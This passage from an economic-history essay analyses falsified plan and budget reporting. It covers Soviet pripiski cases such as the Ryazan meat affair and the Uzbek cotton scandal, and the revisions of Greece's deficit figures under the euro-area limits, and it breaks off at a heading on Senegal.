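Managers who insured themselves with hidden reserves produced the output they reported. In 1958, for example, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, so it reported the correct weight of cotton but overstated its yield per hectare. In all five cases of self-insurance, an insider exposed the manager because of some other abuse, so hidden reserves were probably safe for managers who did nothing else wrong.

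Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk used coinsurance. On 31 August 1943 it reported that it had met the August plan, but it did not do so until 15 September. That left too little time for the September plan, 44 percent of which was still unfinished at the end of the month. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan. Four days later the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories, although the factory did not finish the September tanks until 15 October. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which Harrison thinks is probably how the scheme was discovered. Frauds of this type record output in the wrong month, but the total over a longer period is correct as long as the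 factory catches up.

Simple fraud leaves a permanent gap between reported and actual output. In one case, a transport depot invented journeys for its drivers. In another, officials in Cheliabinsk accepted roofless apartment blocks as complete in 1960. The year before, the city's executive had illegally reduced its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for fulfilling it.

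Joint ventures were nearly all rural and involved more than 12 people on average, compared with five or fewer for the other types of fraud. One version was the "carousel", in which the state counted the same goods twice. In December 1958 the Krasnyi Kholm ward of Kalinin province was going to miss its plan for 38.4 tons of dairy products. Local party and government officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy butter and other dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and neighbouring towns. The agents brought back 1.5 tons, which the farms delivered to the state as their own. The farms lost money because they had paid the retail price and received the lower state buying price, and the purchases left less butter for families in the towns.

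### The potatoes of Ovruch

The other version was the "buy-back", in which no goods had to exist. In 1960 the rural provinces of western Ukraine had to supply 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. On 1 November they were 147,000 tons short, and the Ukrainian government decided to count potatoes that farms promised to store over the winter and ship in the spring.

On 12 November the leaders of Ovruch ward, in Zhitomir province, met the managers of the local collective farms and issued receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms had not delivered. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. A farm that failed to deliver would have to buy its potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. In the spring the farms had no potatoes to ship, so they had to pay the retail price.

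| | Collective farms | Procurement office |
|---|---|---|
| November 1960: "sale" of 2,000 tons at 340 rubles | +680,000 | −680,000 |
| Spring 1961: "buy-back" of 2,000 tons at 700 rubles | −1,400,000 | +1,400,000 |
| Balance in rubles | −720,000 | +720,000 |
| Potatoes shipped east | 0 | 0 |

Both sides had now met their plans. The farms had receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, and the office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin. An auditor who compared the two sets of books would have found that they agreed. The only signs of trouble were the hole of 720,000 rubles in the farms' accounts and the shortage of food in the east. (Similar circular transactions later appeared in the Chinese city of Nanning.)

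The government's decision of 1 November makes the receipts harder to classify. If a farm had the potatoes and meant to ship them, its receipt complied with the new rule, and counting them early was only reclassification. The receipt was a falsification if both the farm and the office knew that the potatoes would never arrive. Harrison treats the penalty clause as part of a scheme in which both sides expected a default, but the clause is weak evidence by itself because honest contracts also have penalty clauses. The party's investigators found stronger evidence in similar schemes in other wards of the province, and for milk and butter as well as potatoes.

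### The Ryazan meat affair

The best-known Soviet falsification grew out of a promise to exceed the plan. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the country to eat as much meat per person as the United States by 1965, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. He chose Ryazan, a farming province southeast of Moscow, as a model for the campaign. Its party leader, Aleksei Larionov, had reported that milk yields tripled between 1953 and 1958. But *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), drawing on the party archives, reports that local officials later admitted that cheating on milk had been going on since about 1954. Khrushchev was therefore relying on a partly false record when he judged how much meat Ryazan could produce.

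The province's legal quota for 1959 was 51,000 tons of meat. On 30 December 1958 its party conference promised 75,000. A few days later an official arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* put the promise on its front page. On 16 December 1959 the province announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons.

Investigators later put the true figure at about 60,000. Their estimates for the other components almost account for the rest of the claim.

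| What Ryazan counted towards its 150,000 tons | Tons | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own meat | about 60,000 | True |
| Meat and cattle bought on markets, often outside the province | 39,500 | Lawful |
| Cattle weighed for the plan but left on the farms to fatten | 31,200 | Allowed in principle, but farms counted some weight twice and invented some animals |
| "Non-goods transactions", in which cooperatives sold meat back to farms and the farms submitted it again | 16,800 | False receipts |
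| Total | 147,500 | |

Gorlizki describes the first three departures from real production as forms of deception, and the whole claim grossly misstated what Ryazan's farms had achieved. But much of it was gaming that the rules for plan reports allowed. Strictly speaking, only the 16,800 tons, which Gorlizki thinks is an underestimate, and an unknown part of the 31,200 tons were falsified. By the investigators' figures, that is between 11 and 32 percent of the announced total.

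Ryazan had exceeded its legal meat quota by about 18 percent without any falsification. Officials counted all the falsely reported meat towards a public pledge that the law did not require.

The central authorities had several chances to discover the fraud. In the spring of 1959, inspectors from the Ministry of Agriculture found deception on 11 state farms in Ryazan province. The investigation stopped after Larionov and two colleagues travelled to Moscow. In October, the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical office became suspicious because Ryazan had come up with some 26,000 tons of meat in under ten days. He sent two officials, but the office recalled them after Larionov demanded it.

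In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district procurement office, described the paper transactions in a letter to Khrushchev and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district's party secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. The secretary also helped collect more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries denying the allegations, and Evtiukhin backed down. Moscow also received a warning about another district, and local officials denied it in a letter with about 60 signatures. Aristov, the senior Moscow official responsible for the region, later asked how the leadership could have disbelieved so many comrades.

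By then Larionov had promised 200,000 tons for 1960. The farms had slaughtered much of their stock and owed almost 350 million rubles, and reports of the fraud were spreading. He killed himself on 22 September 1960, just before Moscow could dismiss him. The party expelled five leading officials in Ryazan and reprimanded others, but nobody there faced criminal charges. Investigations in other provinces led to the largest purge of regional party leaders since Stalin's death, and a few went on trial. In May 1961 a government decree made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, Leonid Brezhnev told him the affair had been his fault.

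Pressure from above does not fully explain Ryazan's falsification, because Kirov province was under similar pressure and falsified much less. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with catching up with Ryazan and was at least as harsh with his subordinates as Ryazan's leader. Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons of meat in 1959, including some 37,000 bought from the population. But it left only 3,100 tons of cattle on the farms, a tenth of Ryazan's figure, and its non-goods transactions came to less than 1,000 tons.

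Gorlizki's explanation is that the fraud depended on trust between officials. Larionov had kept and protected the same district secretaries for years. The five districts with the most non-goods transactions were all run by men he had promoted, and together they accounted for more than a third of the official total. Pcheliakov bullied officials and dismissed them so quickly that few could count on a colleague to cover for a false receipt.

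This is a plausible account of how a large lie becomes possible, but comparing two provinces is not enough to confirm it. Ryazan was Khrushchev's showpiece, so Larionov had more to lose by admitting failure and more protection from inspectors. Either factor could have produced a difference in the same direction.

### Why superiors helped and courts stayed away

Local party and government officials were among the guilty in many of the party cases, because their own reputations depended on whether the farms and factories below them fulfilled their plans. In Cheliabinsk, Krasnyi Kholm and Ovruch, officials who were supposed to supervise those reporting the figures knew of the deception or organised it.

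Stalin had tried to counter this by making a few specialised bodies responsible for telling the truth, including the statistical office, the police and the party's control commission. But even the control commission tended to be lenient. Four out of five of its cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and prosecution was considered in only one in seven. Harrison found no link between the penalty and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the type of scheme.

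Harrison gives several reasons for the leniency shown to managers who falsified reports. Experienced managers were scarce, and the party had invested in them. Managers had to break some rules to get anything done, so their superiors could not easily tell a loyal rule-breaker from a dishonest one. Superiors could also keep evidence of an old offence and use it to control the offender. Sometimes the plan was impossible, and accepting a false report was easier than admitting that the leadership had made a mistake. Harrison argues that the false meat reports in Ryazan were better for consumers in the long run than meeting the quota would have been, because the province could have produced more meat only by slaughtering even more of its animals.

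The treatment of informers also kept cases of falsification from being reported. The leadership praised informers in principle, but they usually had to accuse their own bosses or workmates, who could easily retaliate. Evtiukhin's experience was fairly typical.

Courts were much harsher when the government ordered a crackdown. In the 1946–47 trials, each additional defendant was associated with about five more months on the average sentence and about a year more on the ringleader's, after Harrison controlled for the size of the fraud and the location. The courts evidently regarded conspiracy as worse than lying alone. But a manager in an ordinary year had little reason to expect a trial and could not have predicted the next crackdown.

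### Cotton in Uzbekistan

Harrison's data stop in 1962, but the practice continued. The largest later case involved cotton. For the five-year plan that began in 1976, planners wanted six million tons of raw cotton a year from the Uzbek republic. According to Cucciolla's thesis, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017), the political survival of the republic's leaders came to depend on meeting that figure, whatever the consequences.

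Each year the Soviet state paid for between 270,000 and 340,000 tons of Uzbek cotton that did not exist, as Cucciolla (2017) reports in *Legitimation through Self-Victimization*. The fraud cost the state almost four billion rubles between 1976 and 1983. The nonexistent cotton made up around 5 percent of the target if these figures refer to raw cotton, and a larger share if they refer to fibre, which is cotton with the seeds removed.

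Investigations began quietly in 1983 and turned into a mass purge that officially involved more than 20,000 people. By January 1985, 10 of Uzbekistan's 13 provincial party leaders had lost their posts. From 1986, Moscow sent in hundreds of mostly Russian officials to replace Uzbeks.

The number of people involved does not reliably show how many falsified cotton figures. According to Cucciolla's thesis, only part of the corruption concerned cotton, and officials also used denunciations as weapons in local power struggles. In 1989 a deputy prosecutor general of the Soviet Union accused the two best-known investigators, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, of extorting confessions, including by torture. A commission set up by the Uzbek government that year reviewed more than 40,000 documents and worked with the republic's supreme court to rehabilitate almost 3,500 prisoners.

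Both Soviet and Uzbek accounts of the scandal should be read with care. Brown's *Qoralash* examines how the Soviet press of the 1980s turned it into a story about Uzbek cultural backwardness. Uzbekistan's leaders later presented the purge as colonial repression, which helped justify independence and also suited officials who had taken part in the fraud. Large-scale falsification of cotton reports seems well established, but individual convictions are much less reliable evidence.

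### Small lies or large ones?

Before the archives opened, most of what outsiders knew about *pripiski* came from émigrés, who said that small falsifications were common but large ones were rare. Berliner's informants told him that managers frequently "borrowed" a few days' output from the next month, but considered outright invention a serious crime that few would risk. Later interviewers heard much the same. The archives, however, include records of frauds amounting to a fifth or a quarter of the plan.

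These accounts fit together if the files contain mainly the worst cases. A complaint had to reach Moscow, and the control commission had to choose it from more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects in the late 1950s. An enterprise that reported 100 percent of its plan after producing 99 percent would hardly have been worth an investigator's time. Ministries in the larger republics had to choose which trial cases to summarise, and they may well have picked the more serious ones. The average of 22 or 25 percent therefore describes the frauds that came to Moscow's attention, not Soviet enterprises in general.

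Harrison tried to estimate how many small frauds are missing from the records. He borrowed a ratio from surveys of scientists, in which about 2 percent admitted fabricating data and 34 percent admitted lesser malpractice. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, and if a third of major frauds came to light, only about one minor fraud in a thousand left a record. But this calculation assumes that small frauds greatly outnumbered large ones, so it can't be evidence that they did. The best evidence is still the agreement among the émigrés.

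The émigrés may also have missed large frauds. The Soviet authorities let only low-level personnel leave, and many of them knew about such frauds secondhand. Provincial leaders arranged the biggest schemes, mostly in the countryside, and had strong reason to hide them from junior staff.

Collusion made large lies less dangerous than the émigrés thought. A manager who acts alone in reporting 30 tons of steel that was never made will hear from the customer within days. If the customer, the local party secretary and the accountant are in on the lie, most of the people likely to complain are already involved. However, each new member is another possible informer and wants a share of the gains.

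Harrison suggests that groups of three to five people were the best at staying hidden and that most of them escaped detection. Trials often had one or two defendants but seldom three to five, and large groups were tried more often than he would expect by chance. His inference is reasonable, but the number of defendants is a doubtful measure of a network's size because prosecutors generally left senior accomplices out of the trials.

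### Equal cheating and the national totals

Western economists wanted to know how fast the Soviet economy was growing, but *pripiski* (false additions to reported output) could distort every figure they had. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of "equal cheating". He saw no reason why managers should falsify more in one year than in another. If the degree of falsification stayed constant, reported output would be too high but the growth rate would be about right.

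If enterprises overstate their output by the same percentage every year, reported growth equals true growth, because the overstatement cancels out when one year's total is divided by the previous year's. A change in the overstatement distorts the growth rate. For example, if true growth is 5 percent a year and the overstatement rises from 5 to 8 percent of true output, reported growth that year is 1.05 × 1.08/1.05 − 1, or 8 percent. If the overstatement falls back to 5 percent the next year, reported growth drops to about 2 percent, although true growth is still 5 percent.

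Exaggerated output reports distort long-run average growth much less than growth in a single year. If the exaggeration rises from 5 to 8 percent over ten years, reported growth averages about 5.3 percent a year instead of the true 5 percent.

Nobody tested Nove's law against hard evidence for decades. The economist Gregory Grossman doubted it as early as 1960, and Stephen Shenfield later suggested that managers would cheat more when plans were more ambitious. The party files that Harrison studied give some support to these doubts, because the number of cases peaked during the war, in 1952, and most sharply in 1960, and fell to almost nothing after each peak.

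A peak in cases could come from more fraud or from more policing. Harrison argues that it came from more fraud, because the average loss per case rose with the number of cases, by a little over 10 percent for each additional case in a year. A crackdown should lower the average loss, since investigators would start to pursue smaller offences they had previously ignored. The control commission admitted in 1961 that it had not paid enough attention to warnings about *pripiski* in agriculture.

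This is good evidence, but the 1960 peak is less certain than it looks. Harrison dates each case by the year of the offence, not the year of the investigation. After the Ryazan scandal, Khrushchev approved investigations in other provinces. These would naturally have found offences from 1960, and might have found large ones because investigators were looking for more cases like Ryazan. Harrison's reading still seems more likely, because officials in many provinces had made impossible promises about meat at the same time, but the files probably exaggerate how much worse 1960 was than the years before it.

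The causes of the waves are also uncertain. Harrison found no obvious economic shocks that would explain them, and suggests that managers copied one another. A leader who reported honestly would have looked incompetent when neighbouring provinces were all claiming extraordinary results. Growth in the 1950s had also been unusually steady, so planners may have become more willing to believe good news, and managers may have worried less that a bad year would expose them.

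Harrison does not estimate the effect of plan fraud on the national totals, but he thinks it is unlikely to have biased long-run growth rates by much. Coinsured output mostly turned up a few weeks late, and when investigators caught a large fraud, the enterprise was supposed to remove the false output from its plan report. In Uzbekistan, too, if the false cotton stayed near 5 percent of the harvest, it would have inflated the level of output every year without much affecting its growth.

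False claims could have distorted the national total for a single year. Ryazan claimed 90,000 tons more meat than it produced, equal to about 1 percent of national meat deliveries before the campaign, and other provinces also inflated their claims. It is unclear how much these claims raised the national total, because some of the meat was real and came from neighbouring provinces. That meat would have inflated the total only if both provinces counted it.

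Published Soviet meat production was slightly lower in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959. Harrison takes this as a hopeful sign that statisticians had removed some of the falsely reported meat from the later totals. But farms had also slaughtered animals they needed for breeding, so real production may have fallen. In either case, the 1959 figure remained the basis of comparison because the Soviet authorities never revised published data.

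## Deficit limits in the euro area

Unlike the Soviet authorities, Greece and the European Union have corrected their published figures, revising the Greek budget deficit many times and in enough detail for outsiders to estimate how much of the error was falsification. For 2008, the best-documented year, the errors that investigators called deliberate account for less than a third of the correction.

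The euro-area targets are ceilings, so a government that wants to appear to comply reports too little rather than too much.

### The limits and who reports against them

The treaty behind the euro requires member states to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol sets reference values of 3 percent of GDP for the annual deficit and 60 percent for total debt. In its report on the Greek revisions, Eurostat (2004), the EU's statistical office, explains that the deficit is what all levels of government, including local authorities and social security funds, borrow in a year. The debt is everything they owe at the end of the year, excluding what one part of government owes another.

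A country could not join the euro with a deficit above 3 percent of GDP. The debt limit was looser, because a country with debt above 60 percent of GDP could pass if its debt was falling towards that level quickly enough.

After a country joins, a deficit above 3 percent can start the excessive deficit procedure. The Council makes the final decisions, and its members are governments that report under the same limits. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)1622* (2004) sets out the steps in the Greek case. Greece reported a deficit of 3.2 percent in May 2004, and the Commission opened the procedure that month. On 5 July the Council decided that the deficit was excessive. It gave Greece until November to act and until 2005 to bring the deficit down. In December the Commission concluded that Greece had not acted effectively, which allowed the Council to issue a formal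 notice requiring specific cuts.

Twice a year each government sends Eurostat its deficit and debt for the past four years, together with a planned figure for the current year. Eurostat checks the past figures against common accounting rules and publishes them within about three weeks of the deadline. It can attach a "reservation" if it doubts them, or amend them if it has evidence that they break the rules.

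According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the Greek statistical service compiled the figures for local government and social security. The Ministry of Finance, through its General Accounting Office, compiled those for central government and was fully responsible for the debt figures. The statistical service was also not independent of the ministry, so the ministry that had to keep the deficit down controlled most of the data used to measure it.

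### The 2004 revisions

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 percent of GDP for 2003. It raised this figure to 3.2 percent in May and 4.6 percent in September. In September it also revised the deficits for 2000 to 2002 to around 4 percent, from between 1.4 and 2.0 percent. A new government had taken office that spring and ordered an audit of the public finances. Eurostat had been questioning several of the items for years.

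Eurostat then reviewed the figures for 1997 to 1999. The 1999 deficit mattered most because the EU's convergence report of May 2000, which preceded Greece's entry in 2001, had put it at only 1.6 percent (Andersen 2020, *The Greek data crises*). Eurostat's corrections raised it above the limit.

| Greek deficit for 1999 | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 1.77 |
| Military equipment left out | +0.86 |
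| Payments into state-owned companies | +0.73 |
| Interest added to the debt instead of paid | +0.10 |
| Spending through DEKA, a state-owned company | +0.10 |
| Other bodies' debts taken over by the state | +0.09 |
| Interest on convertible bonds | +0.03 |
| EU grants | −0.24 |
| After the corrections | 3.44 |

Greece would have met the limit if either of the two largest corrections had been left out. The deficit would have been 2.58 percent without the correction for military equipment, and 2.71 percent without the one for state companies. Andersen gives a much higher final figure for 1999, 5.8 percent. If that is right, Greece would have missed the limit even without both corrections.

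Greece's military spending had troubled Eurostat since at least 1996, when Greek officials said that the armed forces kept some of the data secret from the people who compiled the deficit. The rules required governments to record equipment when it was delivered. According to Eurostat's record of an October 2002 meeting in Greece, the authorities said they now had full information on deliveries, so Eurostat closed the matter. The Greek side never formally agreed to that record. In September 2004, the Greek authorities admitted that neither the statistical service nor the finance ministry had received any information on deliveries since 1997. Most military purchases financed by borrowing had been missing from the accounts for seven years.

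That admission shows that the deficits were wrong and the assurance of 2002 was untrue. It is harder to say who knowingly reported a false total, since the officials who filled in the tables may not have known what the armed forces were buying. The corrected figures are also approximate for any single year. Greece, like many other members, used cash payments in place of the missing delivery figures, and payment for a ship can come years before or after it arrives.

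Greece's payments into state companies were closer to reclassification. A government that puts money into a company it owns can record the payment as a purchase of shares, which doesn't add to the deficit, or as a subsidy, which does. Greece had recorded most of its payments as share purchases. The accounting rules had changed in 2000, which left some room for argument, but Eurostat thought most of the payments should have counted as spending even under the old rules, because EU grants earmarked for particular projects had financed them.

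Eurostat found 11 issues of misreporting in all. In November 2004 the Greek finance minister, Giorgios Alogoskoufis, admitted that Greece's deficit had not been below 3 percent in any year since 1999. DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004) reports that Commission officials said Greece's membership of the euro was not in question. A government that joined the euro on a false figure could therefore expect to stay in, even if the false figure was discovered a few years later.

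### Two sets of figures in October 2009

On 2 October 2009, two days before a general election, Greece sent Eurostat its regular autumn figures. The opposition won, and on 21 October Greece sent a second set, which put the 2008 deficit at 7.7 percent of GDP, up from the 5.0 percent that Eurostat had accepted in April. Eurostat's *Euro area and EU27 government deficit at 2.0% and 2.3% of GDP* (2009) reported the new figure the next day, with a reservation about its quality.

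EU finance ministers asked the Commission to investigate. Its report of January 2010 is unusually useful because it judges the corrections one by one.

| Item | Amount | The Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the debt left out | €450 million | Deliberate misreporting |
| Balances of closed government accounts counted as revenue | €300 million | Deliberate misreporting |
| Lump sum from a cancelled swap counted as revenue | €210 million | Deliberate misreporting |
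| Unpaid hospital bills left out, mostly for 2007 and 2008 | about €1 billion | Deliberate misreporting |
| Government guarantees that lenders had called in | about €200 million | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Tax revenue estimated too high | €650 million | Probably an error of method |
| Social security surplus too large | €600 million | Not adequately explained |
| Extra hospital bills added on 21 October | €2.5 billion | Wrong decision on method |

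The interest payments are the clearest case of falsification. Since March, the accounting office's own debt division had calculated the adjustment as €495 million, using a database that listed every loan. The office instead reported €45 million to the statistical service in April and again on 2 October.

The statistical service was at fault as well. It found €3.3 billion in unpaid bills in its survey of hospitals but recorded only €2.3 billion. On 2 October it lowered the reported deficit by changing a figure for EU grants, citing new information on grant applications. The authority that supplied the data said nothing had changed.

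Greek GDP in 2008 was about €239 billion, so the increase in the deficit figure from 5.0 to 7.7 percent of GDP amounts to roughly €6.5 billion. The first three items in the table total €960 million, or 15 percent of that increase. If all the missing hospital bills belonged to 2008, the deliberate part would be about 30 percent. Some of the unexplained items may also have been falsified, but the Commission, though scathing in its report, attributed a good part of the gap to mistakes and disputed decisions.

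One of the disputed decisions made the deficit larger. The finance ministry told the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of hospital bills, about 1 percent of GDP, to 2008. Nobody yet knew the true total, and the Commission saw no justification for putting the whole €2.5 billion in that year. The statistical service objected, and its head complained repeatedly to Eurostat of political interference. He said that the accounting office had first given him figures that produced a deficit of 6.7 percent.

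He was defending his own office's conduct, so his account calls for some caution. But a new government has a reason to move spending into its predecessor's last full year, since voters will blame the predecessor and later deficits will look better by comparison. The 7.7 percent figure was probably more accurate than the 5.0 percent one, but it came from a ministry that also had a stake in the result.

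### The deficit for 2009

On 21 October Greece also raised its planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP. Both numbers were forecasts, because the year had not ended. The increase therefore does not measure how far Greece falsified its statistics, though people often quote it that way. The Commission investigated only past data, and Eurostat does not check governments' plans.

| When published | Deficit for 2009, percent of GDP | What kind of figure |
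|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Government plan |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | Revised government plan |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First result for the full year, with a reservation |
| October 2010 | None | Eurostat withheld the Greek data |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Result after checks of the source data |
| Spring 2011 | 15.4 | Unchanged |

The Commission attributed the increase in the planned deficit to the economic crisis, budget overruns in an election year and accounting decisions. The Council of the European Union (2010) also found overruns. The public wage bill had exceeded its target by about 0.7 percent of GDP, and Greece had only partly carried out the savings it announced in June 2009. A forecast can be dishonest if the forecaster already knows it will be wrong, but proving this of the 3.7 percent forecast would require evidence of what the ministry expected in the spring.

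The figures published from April 2010 onwards describe a year that had finished. An EU official told MNI (2010) that the 13.6 percent was no surprise, because both sides had understood that the earlier number, by then 12.7 percent, was an uncertain forecast. Eurostat warned in April that the deficit figure might rise by another 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, because it still had doubts about the social security surplus, which public bodies counted as part of government, and certain currency swaps.

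The deficit figure eventually rose by 1.8 points. Eurostat (2010) left Greece out of its October release while it checked the underlying public accounts with the Greek statistical office and the Court of Auditors. Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010) reports that Eurostat, using auditing powers it had gained that summer, put the deficit at 15.4 percent and the debt at 126.8 percent. Central Banking's *Greece deficit revision sparks default concerns from analysts* reports that Eurostat kept the 2009 deficit figure at 15.4 percent the following spring. Greek prosecutors later charged Andreas Georgiou, who headed the new independent statistical office, with inflating the deficit.

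The rise in the deficit figure from 3.7 to 15.4 percent reflects a failed forecast, real overspending, changes in what counted as government and the correction of bad data. The published totals don't show how much each contributed, so the 11.7-point difference is not a measure of falsification.

### A check that assumed good faith

Eurostat had watched Greece more closely than any other member. Greece sent in ten sets of figures between 2005 and 2009, and Eurostat attached reservations to five of them. It made special visits to examine Greek methods, which it did in no other country. These efforts had some effect. After its visits in 2008, the reported deficit for 2007 rose from 2.8 to 3.5 percent of GDP, which put it over the limit.

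Yet Eurostat missed the false interest figure in April 2009, largely because it had no power to audit. After the 2004 scandal, the Commission had asked for routine inspections of all members and a general right to the information it needed. The Council granted less, allowing only exceptional visits that could not go beyond "the purely statistical domain". A visiting statistician could discuss how Greece ought to record interest, but had no right to open the ledgers and check that the reported figure matched the database.

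Even when Eurostat asked for proof, the evidence came from the government it was checking. In April 2009 Eurostat queried Greece's hospital debts, and Greece sent official Ministry of Health documents certifying that the amounts were correct.

The European Commission conceded in 2010 that the whole system depended on good faith and that deliberate misreporting "is not foreseen in the regulation", even though Eurostat had published a long report on Greek misreporting in 2004. The member governments had seen that report and still refused to let Eurostat inspect their books. They wanted to protect themselves from scrutiny, though many may have had nothing worse to hide than awkward classifications.

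A Greek citizen complained to the European Ombudsman that Eurostat should have audited the figures for 2008 and 2009. In 2011 the Ombudsman decided that Eurostat had made a plausible case that it had no power to do so at the time, and he found no maladministration. He did not settle the legal question definitively. One difficulty was that the complaint was in Greek, in which the same word can mean "audit", "control" or "check".

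### Lowering the figure without lying

Other governments have also lowered their deficits by choosing convenient accounting treatments. A common method is the one-off operation, which brings in money once but leaves later budgets no better off, or even worse off. In 1997, the year used to decide which countries would join the euro first, France Télécom paid the French state 37.5 billion francs, and in return the state took over the company's future pension costs. The payment cut that year's deficit by almost half a percent of GDP, while most of the pensions were due much later. Eurostat accepted this treatment, so it was not falsification, but it hardly strengthened France's finances.

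Some disputes about classification take place in public. In October 2009, in the same release as its reservation about Greece's figures, Eurostat raised Britain's reported deficits for 2005 to 2008 by about £1 billion a year because it wanted the proceeds of mobile-phone licences sold in 2000 recorded consistently. In March 2005 it had declined to validate Italy's figures as well as Greece's, in Italy's case mainly because of how the country had recorded certain payments.

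Greece's currency swaps are harder to classify. In 2001 Greece made a series of deals with Goldman Sachs that exchanged debts in dollars and yen for debts in euros at invented exchange rates. Suppose a country owes $10 billion, worth €11 billion at the market rate, and a bank agrees to swap the debt at a rate that values it at €9 billion. The country's recorded debt immediately falls by €2 billion. The bank recovers the €2 billion through larger payments in later years, so the country has in effect taken out a loan that does not appear in its recorded debt.

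Market Oracle's *Falsification of Greek public finance data*, an opinion article, cites Eurostat figures of €2.8 billion in undisclosed debt from the 2001 swaps and €5.1 billion after a restructuring in 2005. Both amounts were small relative to Greece's total debt, which was around 100 percent of GDP. Greece had qualified for the euro on figures for earlier years, so the swaps cannot have secured its entry, although some accounts claim they did.

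Goldman Sachs said that the deals complied with Eurostat's principles at the time and that the Greek government agreed, according to International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs details 2001 Greek derivative trades*. Eurostat's own 2002 accounting guide gives this defence some support, because it described a very similar swap, according to *Eurostat rules described 'Greek-type' swap*. The swaps therefore look like reclassification in 2001.

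In 2008 Eurostat changed its rules so that such swaps would show up in the debt figures, as FX Markets' *Greek woes focus attention on role of Eurostat* reports. From then on, leaving them out was falsification if the officials responsible knew about them. Greece did not declare any of them until after Eurostat sent a formal request in February 2010, according to American Banker's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*. Eurostat says it learned of the swaps that year. But the magazine *Risk* had described the transaction in 2003, and a Goldman official testified that Eurostat had been told, according to Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps*.

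### Debt that grows faster than the deficits

A government that hides spending from its deficit usually still has to borrow the money, so its debt goes up even though the deficit doesn't. Economists therefore look at the stock-flow adjustment, which is the part of the change in debt that the deficit doesn't explain:

stock-flow adjustment = rise in debt − deficit.

According to figures Eurostat published in October 2009, Greek debt rose by €41.8 billion between the end of 2005 and the end of 2008. The deficits for those three years add up to €32.9 billion, which leaves €8.9 billion of the increase unexplained. Debt rose by more than the deficit every year, by between 1.0 and 1.6 percent of GDP.

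A single large gap between a country's deficit and the rise in its debt is weak evidence of falsification. In the same release, the Netherlands had a surplus of €4.2 billion in 2008, yet its debt rose by €88 billion because the government had borrowed to rescue its banks. The government had acquired assets with the money and hidden nothing. Exchange rates and the timing of payments can also cause such gaps. A gap is more suspicious when it always goes in the same direction and the country has no obvious increase in assets to explain it.

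Three studies have examined whether the EU's limits encouraged such manoeuvres. Koen and van den Noord (2005), in *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, catalogued one-off operations and creative accounting in the public accounts of EU members from 1993. They concluded that governments were more likely to use them when the limits were binding. The catalogue would miss any operation that was well hidden.

*What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) compares the stock-flow adjustments of EU members before and after the limits took effect. These adjustments are the changes in a government's debt that its reported deficit doesn't explain. Under the limits, governments that reduced their reported deficits tended to have larger adjustments, which suggests that they shifted part of the deficit there. The effect was strongest for deficits caused by recessions, when genuine cuts are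 most painful.

In *It Isn't Just about Greece*, Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014) found that domestic politics also mattered. Governments used fiscal gimmicks to hide election-year deficits from the EU where budgets were not very transparent. Voters and outsiders find it harder to track public money in such countries, so gimmicks are more likely to work.

This is fairly strong evidence that the limits changed how governments kept their accounts, but not that falsification was widespread, because a stock-flow adjustment can be lawful, unlawful or innocent. The three studies measure gaming, which was probably mostly reclassification.

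### How far the limits explain Greece

The deficit limit gave Greece a motive, and the deliberate errors all made the deficit look smaller, which careless bookkeeping alone would not do so consistently. But the 3 percent limit does not explain the size of the false figures well. For 2001 and 2002, Greece reported a deficit of 1.4 percent when the true figure was 3.7. A ministry that lied only to pass would have reported 2.9 percent and taken far less risk. In April 2009, Greece reported 5.0 percent for 2008, which was 2 points over the limit even though it had falsified some of the accounts.

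Greece may have been trying to satisfy the Council, which it had promised lower deficits each year, as well as the investors it had to borrow from and the voters in an upcoming election. A smaller deficit would help with all three, whether or not it was below 3 percent. It is also possible that several offices slightly understated their own items without anyone tracking the total.

The Commission put much of the blame for Greece's unreliable statistics on weak administration and politics. Greek offices passed figures to one another by telephone, with no written record of who had approved them. There were 385 funds outside the regular budget, and hospitals did not properly record what they owed. The Commission described the statistics as open to "political pressures and electoral cycles" and noted that both large revisions followed elections. The deficit limit was the same before and after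 each election, so it cannot explain the timing of the revisions. Each election had brought in a new government, whose ministers had no reason to defend the old figures.

If the limits alone were enough to cause falsification, more countries should have been caught, because the 26 EU members other than Greece reported against the same reference values. In October 2009, ten of them reported 2008 deficits above the 3 percent limit. The Commission concluded that the events in Greece were "not considered as systemic".

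That conclusion deserves some scepticism, because Eurostat had no power to audit governments and had examined Greece far more closely than other members. The Commission also had a stake in defending a system it ran. European Commission (2004) had been more willing to criticise Eurostat's work and the whole reporting system. Still, Eurostat singled Greece out because its figures were repeatedly wrong, and few other members were probably hiding deficits on that scale. The better explanation is that the limits gave most governments some reason to understate their deficits, while in Greece the finance ministry could also change the figures and expect its statisticians to pass them on.

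### Senegal

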